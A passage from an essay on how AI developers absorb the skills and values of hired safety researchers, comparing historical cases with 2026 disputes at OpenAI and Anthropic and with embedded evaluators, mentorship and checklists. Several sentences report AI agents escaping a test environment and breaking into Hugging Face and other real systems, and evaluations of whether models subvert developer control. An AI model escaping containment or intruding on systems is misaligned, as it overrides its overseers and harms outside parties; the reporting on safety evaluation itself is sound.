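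The managers who left Fremont presumably still had the skills they had learned there, as the first view would predict. But they lacked the authority to stop another plant's line and no longer worked beside the people who had taught them. GM's failure does not show which loss did more harm.

### Pixar's leaders at Disney

In 2006 Disney bought Pixar, the studio that had made *Toy Story*, for about $7.4 billion in shares. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, put two of Pixar's leaders in charge of Disney's own animation studio, which had been struggling. Ed Catmull became president of both studios and John Lasseter became their chief creative officer.

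Catmull described what they did in his memoir, *Creativity, Inc.* (2014). They kept the two studios separate and would not let either do production work for the other, even when one was in trouble. Disney agreed to leave a long list of Pixar's practices alone. At Disney's studio, Catmull and Lasseter abolished a group of managers who had closely supervised productions. They also introduced a version of Pixar's Braintrust, a meeting in which experienced film-makers criticise an unfinished film frankly but cannot order its director to change anything.

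This arrangement differed from both of those in the contact illustration. Nearly all of Pixar's staff had little to do with Disney's, so they could keep their habits, while two people with authority over both studios brought some of those habits to Disney. It helped that the two studios did the same kind of work, and that Disney's film-makers could see how well Pixar's films had done.

Disney's studio released *Tangled* in 2010 and *Frozen*, which won an Academy Award, in 2013. Catmull wrote that most of the staff were still the people who had worked there when he and Lasseter arrived. If so, replacing the workforce cannot explain the recovery. But it is hard to tell how much the new way of giving criticism contributed, because the studio also got new leaders with excellent judgement about stories. Catmull also had a strong incentive to credit the culture he had spent decades building, and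 box-office takings, like an analyst's ranking, are a poor measure of culture.

Not everyone adapted. Lasseter replaced Chris Sanders as director of a film in production, and Sanders left for a rival studio. The newcomers' authority let them change the studio quickly, but it also let them remove people who might have had good reasons to disagree.

Lasseter went on leave in November 2017 after apologising for unwanted hugs and other behaviour that had made staff uncomfortable, and he left at the end of 2018. Catmull gave up his post at about the same time. Jennifer Lee, who had written and co-directed *Frozen*, took over Lasseter's role at Disney's studio. She had made her name there under the Pixar leaders, so their way of working had at least produced a successor. It is unclear how much of that way of working outlasted them, since later hits and failures could have many other causes.

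### Von Braun's rocket team

At the end of the Second World War, the United States Army recruited von Braun and roughly 120 of the engineers who had developed Germany's V-2 missile. It wanted their skills enough to overlook that von Braun had been a Nazi Party member and an SS officer, and that concentration camp prisoners had built the missiles in conditions that killed thousands of them. The team later used many of the same engineering habits to send astronauts to the Moon. This case shows that skills and habits can move to a new employer regardless of the values they served at the old one.

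For the first five years the Germans had little influence. The Army kept them at a base in Texas, where they advised on captured V-2s and had no large project of their own. In 1950 the Army moved them to Huntsville, Alabama, and gave them missiles to develop. In 1960 the group joined NASA, together with more than 4,000 other staff, and became the core of its Marshall Space Flight Center. Von Braun directed the center, and Germans from the original team headed most of its laboratories.

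So the Americans at Huntsville mostly joined the Germans' organisation, although the Germans were the newcomers to the country. Young engineers learned the job from laboratory heads who had worked with von Braun since the 1930s or 1940s. The team's ways lasted longer than one would expect from the ratio alone, which was about one German to 40 others.

One of those ways was to build early versions of a rocket in the centre's own workshops before handing production to a contractor. According to Dunar and Waring's history of Marshall, *Power to Explore* (1999), this kept the engineers' practical skills fresh and helped them supervise contractors. It also dealt with the problem Graham and Yudkowsky raised, because engineers who had built the rocket themselves could recognise bad work.

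The team's authority had limits. It liked to test a rocket one stage at a time, flying the first stage with dummy upper stages before risking the real ones. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight from NASA's headquarters, decided that the Saturn V Moon rocket would fly with all its stages working on its first flight. The Germans thought this reckless but went along with it, and the flight succeeded in 1967. Von Braun later conceded that the Moon landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without the change, so NASA was probably right in this instance. His team had kept a habit for decades and gave it up when someone above it set a deadline, as the fourth view would predict.

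Other NASA centres kept their own ways of working, so even this large and long-lasting group changed only one centre. Von Braun left Huntsville for NASA's headquarters in 1970. Over the next few years NASA cut Marshall's staff heavily, and most of the German veterans retired or lost their senior posts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 space shuttle accident that killed seven astronauts. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that Marshall's engineers still believed in the rigorous standards of von Braun's day, but by then also had to satisfy schedules, budgets and many bureaucratic rules. They approved the launch despite following those rules closely.

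## What happened when AI developers hired safety researchers

Like Marshall's engineers, safety researchers at AI developers have to reconcile their standards with a launch schedule. Developers hired many of them partly for their judgement about which systems are too dangerous to run or release. Several of the best known worked at OpenAI. One group left together and founded a competitor, Anthropic, where they could set the rules themselves. Others joined OpenAI or its competitors individually, under existing managers.

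### A group that founded its own company

Around the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned, and several colleagues left with him or soon afterwards. They founded Anthropic in 2021. His sister Daniela had led safety and policy, Jack Clark had directed policy, Tom Brown had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3, and Chris Olah had studied the inner workings of neural networks. The group could also build a leading AI model without anyone else's help, so the description of the founders as former safety staff in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* is too narrow.

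Amodei has said in interviews that the group shared two convictions at OpenAI. They thought models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give models good values, so somebody also had to work on safety. He has also said that arguing with someone else's vision for a company is unproductive, and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. The founders kept their research methods too. Olah continued to trace what the parts of a neural network do. Amodei and Brown had helped develop a way to train models on human feedback, which Anthropic used on its first chatbots. Published papers confirm that the methods continued, but the evidence for the shared convictions is mostly the founders' own accounts.

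At first, Anthropic's founders had no existing staff to win over, and they decided what people would be promoted for. The company has since grown to thousands of employees, most of whom never worked with the founders at OpenAI, and it competes for customers with much richer companies.

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. This was better evidence of values than a mission statement, because the company could have lost its position by keeping the promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

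The founders were still in charge, and the pressure came from competitors, not from a new owner or outside manager. Critics can argue that the founders gave up the value once competition made it hard to uphold, but the founders may still have held it and no longer believed that pausing alone would make anyone safer. *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers everywhere slow down and give independent auditors the same access as employees. His proposal gives the second reading some support, although a company loses much less by asking everyone to slow down than by stopping on its own.

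Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had resigned about two weeks before the new policy took effect. In his farewell letter, which Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quoted, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in wider society, so the letter is not a verdict on Anthropic alone. He gave no specific reason for leaving, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that he planned to study poetry. Still, the letter shows that a senior employee of a company founded on these values felt constant pressure to set them aside.

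The founders' caution did not prevent accidents either. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had broken into somebody's real computer system during a security test, this time in January. Rai (2026) reported in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that the company then extended its review to about 481 million transcripts. The incident counts against Anthropic's precautions, but the very large search for similar incidents looks like the habit of distrusting one's own results.

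### The Superalignment team

OpenAI was already growing fast when it set up a team of safety researchers, called Superalignment, in July 2023 to find out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind in 2021.

That November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days, after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Leike and three other employees known for their concerns about safety appeared not to have signed, although Leike called on the board to resign. They may have had various reasons for not signing, but the episode suggests they belonged to a small minority.

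Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. He also complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company closed the team the same week and described this as integrating its members more deeply into the rest of the company's research.

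OpenAI's plan had some logic, since a company can make good use of a specialist in every team, but it had few specialists left to distribute. Transformer checked ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for superalignment research, and found only three still at OpenAI in May 2024. The number of possible pairs of colleagues within the group had therefore fallen from 45 to three, or 7% of the original number. By late August one of the three, Collin Burns, had also left, according to Fortune (2024). Not all of the ten had worked in the superalignment team, so the fall in pairs is only a rough guide to how much joint know-how OpenAI had lost.

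Leike easily took his skills to Anthropic, where he was at work within weeks. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* listed his topics as scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. His old team's first results had been on weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. Others followed him, including Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's model policy team and later joined Anthropic to work under him, as The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported. But Anthropic's reputation for safety did not keep everyone there. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, joined in August 2024 and left for a start-up about six months later.

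The clearest evidence that safety researchers did not always adopt their employer's values came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI. He resigned in April 2024, after two years there, because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

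OpenAI also dismissed two researchers that month, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner has said he was really fired for taking his worries about security to the board. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

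### Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested whether a new model could help someone do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. This was the company's safety work most closely tied to delaying a release, since a sufficiently alarming result ought to hold a model back. But under OpenAI's rules, an internal committee only makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

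The team's leaders changed often. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, but by April 2025 he had moved to a healthcare team. Candela presented the move as his own choice, calling himself an intern who was glad to be writing code again. OpenAI told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in revising its rules on catastrophic risk, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

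In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, at a base salary of up to $555,000. Altman announced in February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro had taken the job. He came from an AI safety team at Anthropic, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). He was a single hire, brought in to lead work that had lost two leaders in two years.

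OpenAI reorganised the work around him within six months. In July its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving after two years in the job, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company had made a similar change less than two years before. Glaese had relevant experience from leading work at DeepMind on a chatbot that followed written rules. But the job itself was difficult, because it made one executive responsible for both the progress of research and its safety, and she would have to choose when the two conflicted.

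News of the merger came out on 10 July. Over the next few days, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The merger was therefore not a response to the attack, and was too recent to be a likely cause.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the people in charge of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on the newspaper's report,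 now includes the denial and an acknowledgement that OpenAI should have been asked for its side before publication.

Both sides agreed that senior specialists in existing teams now handled each type of risk, but they disagreed about whether those specialists still formed a team. On the group view, that depends on whether the specialists still review one another's results before a release. The spokesperson's reply to Constantin did not mention Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired to lead the specialists.

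### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had worked at Anthropic and then at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, according to MATS's profile, *Tomek Korbak*. Balesni came from Apollo Research, where he studied strategic deception by AI models, according to The Org's *Mikita Balesni*.

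In 2025, while still at those organisations, Korbak and Balesni led a paper written with researchers from several competing developers. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so a person or program reading it can sometimes catch a plan to cheat. The paper warned that some ways of training models could make this reasoning unreadable. Both men were therefore already used to working with people outside their own organisation when they joined OpenAI.

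OpenAI made use of the habit after the Hugging Face attack, when it let two outside groups examine its internal records. They were Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for both. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up, according to the letter that the three later published. More than a thousand employees of AI companies used the word in an open letter in July.

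News outlets reported what OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired said about the dismissals (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026; The Indian Express, 2026; Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why they lost their jobs | For raising safety concerns or working with outside groups | For breaking policies on sensitive information more than once |
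| Contact with outsiders | Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and Balesni took out sensitive details before sharing anything | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| The reasons they heard | A few spoken words about METR or other safety groups, in the two men's cases | A thorough investigation found a serious breach of trust, with details kept private |
| The effect on colleagues | Former colleagues are afraid to speak | Staff hold critical debates about safety every day |

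Wang's case differed from the other two. She wrote that the company had dismissed her for looking at an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers may break a rule that many of their colleagues also break, and managers may enforce it only against the ones who have become a nuisance. To find out, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same things. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but OpenAI could still have given the three researchers its reasons in writing. Korbak said he had received nothing in writing.

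Some evidence supports OpenAI. The company had tolerated open criticism for some time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recalled a post in which Korbak said that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including that it keep its promise to let outside assessors in. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. By his account, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. That record justifies suspicion, but it can't establish what happened to these three people.

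If OpenAI's staff believe that the company dismissed three colleagues for talking to METR, they will probably talk to METR less, even if the company had a good reason that it did not disclose. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, careful employees will avoid even some contact that the company would allow.

### Robinson's essay and California's lawsuit

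David Robinson resigned soon afterwards and explained why in *The Atlantic*, under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its framework for catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He thought OpenAI released systems first and strengthened safeguards when problems appeared.

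Robinson blamed what Schein would have called an underlying assumption. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quoted him as writing that OpenAI's approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arose. He argued that humility does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) gave nuclear engineering and aviation as his examples. The article also reported that he felt he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but had found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

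OpenAI answered that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. In August that year it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved a public release after safety tests. The August pause came after the Hugging Face attack, which fits Robinson's complaint that the company acts once something has gone wrong. But his description is probably too sweeping, because a company that cared only about speed would not have held back a finished model.

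On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed above safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

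OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and heavily edited documents, while Pusateri said that it had dealt constructively with his office. No court has yet tested the allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

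The attack is good evidence that OpenAI's containment failed, but it doesn't show that the company's culture caused the failure. Anthropic's models also broke into other people's systems, on a smaller scale, although its founders had set up the company partly to be more careful. Bonta would have a stronger case if he could show that managers had overruled warnings from staff. The lawsuit may reveal such warnings, if there were any. It may also give OpenAI another reason to control what its employees tell outsiders.

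### Between developers and evaluators

Some researchers have decided that they can do more from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition makes every leading developer spend too little on safety, and that the public needs independent checks because it can't see what is happening inside these companies. He also wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. If he is right, safety researchers kept their values at Anthropic, but those values did not determine how fast the company moved.

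Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time. He had enjoyed his work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both men made roughly the choice Joe Rogero recommends to engineers who ask him about working for a leading developer. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September, and he criticised the race between developers as a whole.

People also move in the other direction, usually with much less publicity. Ollie Matthews went from the AI Security Institute to OpenAI's alignment team, according to his MATS profile. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, is now the institute's chief technology officer, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*.

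Researchers move between employers so often that much of the field's know-how is probably shared by a community that spans employers, as it was among the builders of TEA lasers. These researchers keep their judgement current by talking to one another, so a developer that hires one and restricts those conversations may protect its secrets but gradually weaken the skill it hired her for.

### Skill, openness and the power to delay

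From outside, the developers appear to have got the technical skill they wanted. None of the disputes described here was about whether a researcher could do the work. Leike resumed his research at a competitor within weeks, and OpenAI praised the contributions of the three people it had just dismissed. However, companies tend to be polite about former staff, and one that hired someone who only seemed skilled might never have found out.

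The researchers kept their habit of openness with outsiders when they moved to OpenAI, and for a while the company benefited from it. The METR and Redwood investigation depended on somebody inside who knew what the investigators needed and was willing to explain it. But an employer can't fully control what outsiders do with what they learn, so this habit is more likely than technical skill to bring a researcher into conflict with her managers. OpenAI and the three researchers both say they favour working with outside evaluators, but they disagree about who may tell the evaluators what. That disagreement usually becomes clear only after somebody has told them something.

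No researcher can bring the power to delay a release with her. The Superalignment team was promised computing power but, by Leike's account, had no means of getting it. Robinson could describe a model's risks in a report but did not have the final say on its launch date. Anthropic's founders did have the power to stop, but in 2026 they withdrew their promise to use it. Authority therefore seems necessary for keeping an expensive standard, though it was not enough to make Anthropic keep its promise once competitors were close behind.

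OpenAI has since given one safety researcher formal authority of this kind. In September 2026 it announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and that of its non-profit foundation (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation project became METR, and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety practices across the company. OpenAI has said that this committee can delay a release. Christiano has more power there than he could have had as an employee, but whether he and his colleagues will use it won't be clear until OpenAI has a model that is both dangerous and profitable.

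### Loud departures and quiet successes

Nearly all of these cases became public because somebody left. Journalists report a resignation letter that mentions human extinction, but not that a researcher persuaded her manager to run another week of tests. Suppose a developer employs 200 safety researchers and 11% leave in a year, the first-year rate for ordinary recruits in J. Daniel Kim's study. If three of the 22 who leave publish essays, the public will still learn almost nothing about the other 19 or the 178 who stayed.

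Even worried employees rarely leave. Wang reported that 1,386 employees had signed the July letter on pacing, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of the leading developers' staff. Only a handful of them have resigned in public. The rest may be changing decisions from the inside, or may have grown used to losing arguments.

Silence can also hide failures, because some people who leave over safety have signed an agreement not to speak, still own shares or want to work in the industry again. The published cases are good evidence of what can go wrong when a developer hires safety researchers, but they can't show how often it does. Developers could partly answer this by publishing how many times a safety objection delayed a release and how many times managers heard one and went ahead.

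## Getting research practices without buying the team

A developer that cannot hire or keep the safety researchers it wants has other ways to learn what they know. It can borrow experts from another organisation for a few months, or have newcomers work under somebody experienced. It can also ask experts to write down their methods, or train software to imitate them. Most of the laboratories that learned to build the TEA laser did so through visits and telephone calls, so a developer may not need to buy a team.

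### Assessors on loan

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Apollo therefore called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with an employee's access but remain employed elsewhere.

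Sam Altman seemed to agree. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit such people, he said that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI's promise to provide some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

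| Assessor | What it studies | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | It may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
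| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage OpenAI's models to subvert its control over them, that demanding tests cannot provoke the models into trying, that no model has tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

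For this work, OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, data and training-run results, including rewards and the available traces of the models' reasoning. Apollo can also question partly trained models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, said the access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unflattering.

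OpenAI also chooses which employees the assessors may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with any other employee who approaches them. This rule is awkward for assessors trying to learn how the company works, because an employee outside the approved list may be the only one who has noticed a problem.

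Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers what employees say. For example, if an engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for a fortnight, Apollo can publish this only after establishing it some other way or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

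### The promise and the pilot

Critics said these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee under those limits. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

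In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and that it had set different terms for each organisation. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, though its complaints about the terms do not depend on the lawsuit. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the investigations valuable, but pointed out that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

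OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Transluce's first engagement lasts only six weeks, but the two organisations intend to continue for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would receive information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would bring an outsider much closer to the decisions that safety researchers inside OpenAI have complained about.

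The critics are right about the promise, since employees are not normally limited to four months, one subject and a list of permitted colleagues. But the pilot could still produce good findings, because a narrow question with the right data is often easier to answer than a broad one. Apollo Research itself had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a developer's decisions. More access to Slack would not increase that influence.

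### What remains when the assessors leave

OpenAI will at least keep the findings. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, it received a 61-page internal report after an earlier three-week trial with METR and Redwood Research, and said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. Such findings are easy to pass on once somebody has noticed them, as with the length of the lead in the TEA laser.

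Learning to find the next weakness is harder. The Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov by working beside him, but Apollo's six will spend much of their time studying OpenAI's models and records. They will probably learn more about OpenAI than OpenAI learns about their methods. A few approved researchers may learn something by answering their questions, since a good question shows where an expert thinks the trouble is. Some of OpenAI's staff have already had longer to learn from Apollo, because the two organisations previously worked together to test methods meant to stop models from scheming.

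Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks better for teaching. Its interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network, will work on OpenAI's training runs and help OpenAI's staff find and repair faults. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. If the report is accurate, OpenAI is now getting some of Goodfire's expertise without buying the company.

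Teaching and assessment conflict, however. An assessor who helps to repair a training method will later have to judge her own work. If she stays out of the repair, she can judge it more freely, but OpenAI's researchers will learn less from her. An organisation that wants both would do better to borrow different people for each, as OpenAI has partly done.

An advantage of borrowing an assessor over hiring one is that the host's bonuses have less influence on her standards, because a manager elsewhere decides her pay and promotion. She isn't fully protected from the host's influence, since her employer may want to be invited back. When her four months end, she takes her standards with her, so the host has benefited from another organisation's working culture without acquiring it.

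A host could test what its own researchers had learned from the assessors by planting several faults in a model and counting how many they found. It would run the test before the assessors arrived and again, with new faults, a few months after they left. A better score would suggest that the researchers had retained some skill from the assessors, although they might also have improved through practice. The test would provide little evidence of whether they looked for faults unasked.

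### Learning under a mentor

Apprenticeship takes longer and aims directly at this problem. A newcomer works on real research under an experienced person, who sees her attempts and corrects them. MATS and Anthropic both run such programmes in AI safety. MATS fellows work full-time for a few months, and some stay on for six months or more. MATS has trained several hundred people since late 2021.

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes for its *Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024). Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable.

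The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni MATS could have heard from, and people whose careers had gone well were probably more willing to answer. But even if everyone who didn't respond had left the field, about 36% of the total would still have been in it. The survey is decent evidence that many trainees stay in AI safety. It does little to show that the programme made them care about safety, because people who apply to spend months on the subject usually care about it already.

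In December 2024, Anthropic announced a fellowship that would fund a first group of 10 to 15 people for six months. It later reported that more than 80% of its fellows had produced papers and that over 40% of the first group had joined the company full-time. If that group was as large as planned, Anthropic hired about five people after watching them work for six months. A fellowship therefore also serves as the kind of trial that Paul Graham recommended.

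These figures describe where trainees went. *Scientific Elite* (1977), a study of Nobel laureates by the American sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, gives more insight into what trainees learn. Of the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning work in the United States by 1972, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. When Zuckerman asked what they had gained, they emphasised facts and techniques less than standards of work and learning which problems were worth their time.

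Laureates choose their students carefully, though, and ambitious students seek out laureates. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to separate the effects of training from those of selection. They used academic family trees covering nearly 40,000 scientists, who published more than 1.1 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017.

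Ma and colleagues compared students whose mentors later won a major prize with students whose mentors never did. At the time of the training, the two groups of mentors had similar records and reputations, so they should have attracted similar students. Yet the future winners' protégés were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. Ma and colleagues concluded that the future winners already had an ability that their records did not show, and that their students had learned it.

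The most successful protégés worked on their own topics rather than continuing their mentors' research, and they wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. This suggests they had learned something more general than a subject, such as how to choose a problem or when to believe a result. Mentorship of this kind also suits a host that wants people to apply a careful way of working to new questions.

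The matching leaves one other explanation open. Even if a mentor's later fame did not attract the student, it may have helped her afterwards, because famous scientists nominate people for prizes and write influential references. Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) provides some independent evidence that training matters. He studied doctoral students in mathematics in Germany, where the Nazi government expelled many professors from 1933 for reasons unrelated to how well their students were doing. Students whose departments lost distinguished mathematicians did worse. He estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points. But students lost the expelled professors' contacts as well as their teaching, so the study does not entirely separate the effects of the two.

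Of the alternatives, apprenticeship has the strongest support in these studies as a way to pass on research judgement. There is less evidence that a company can run an apprenticeship itself. A company with no experts has no mentors and would have to send its staff elsewhere, as Toyota sent Fremont's team leaders to Japan. Experts who do mentor lose some of their research time for months, and the trainee may then join a competitor.

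She also has to keep her new habits in her next job, where her managers may judge her on releases. A host would do better to train several people together and give them a manager who learned the same way.

### Putting the practice in writing

A document is the cheapest way to spread a practice, and hospitals have tested how well it works. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a surgical checklist, with items such as confirming the patient's identity and having team members introduce themselves. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* that the share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist.

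Ontario then told its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared death rates at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted the checklists. The rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that many of Ontario's staff had probably not really used the list. A nurse can tick a box for a conversation that nobody had. Ontario's hospitals also started with fewer deaths, so they had less room to improve. The first study had no comparison group, so something other than the list may have helped its eight hospitals. Still, the contrast is what one would expect from Schein's account of culture. Hospitals can copy the visible practice in a week, but a junior nurse will not stop a surgeon if she assumes that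 he will make her regret it.

A research group could write a similar list for its two-week attack on a result. The list would remind an experienced researcher of the usual faults she might miss on a bad day, but it would not give a newcomer her judgement.

### Putting it in software

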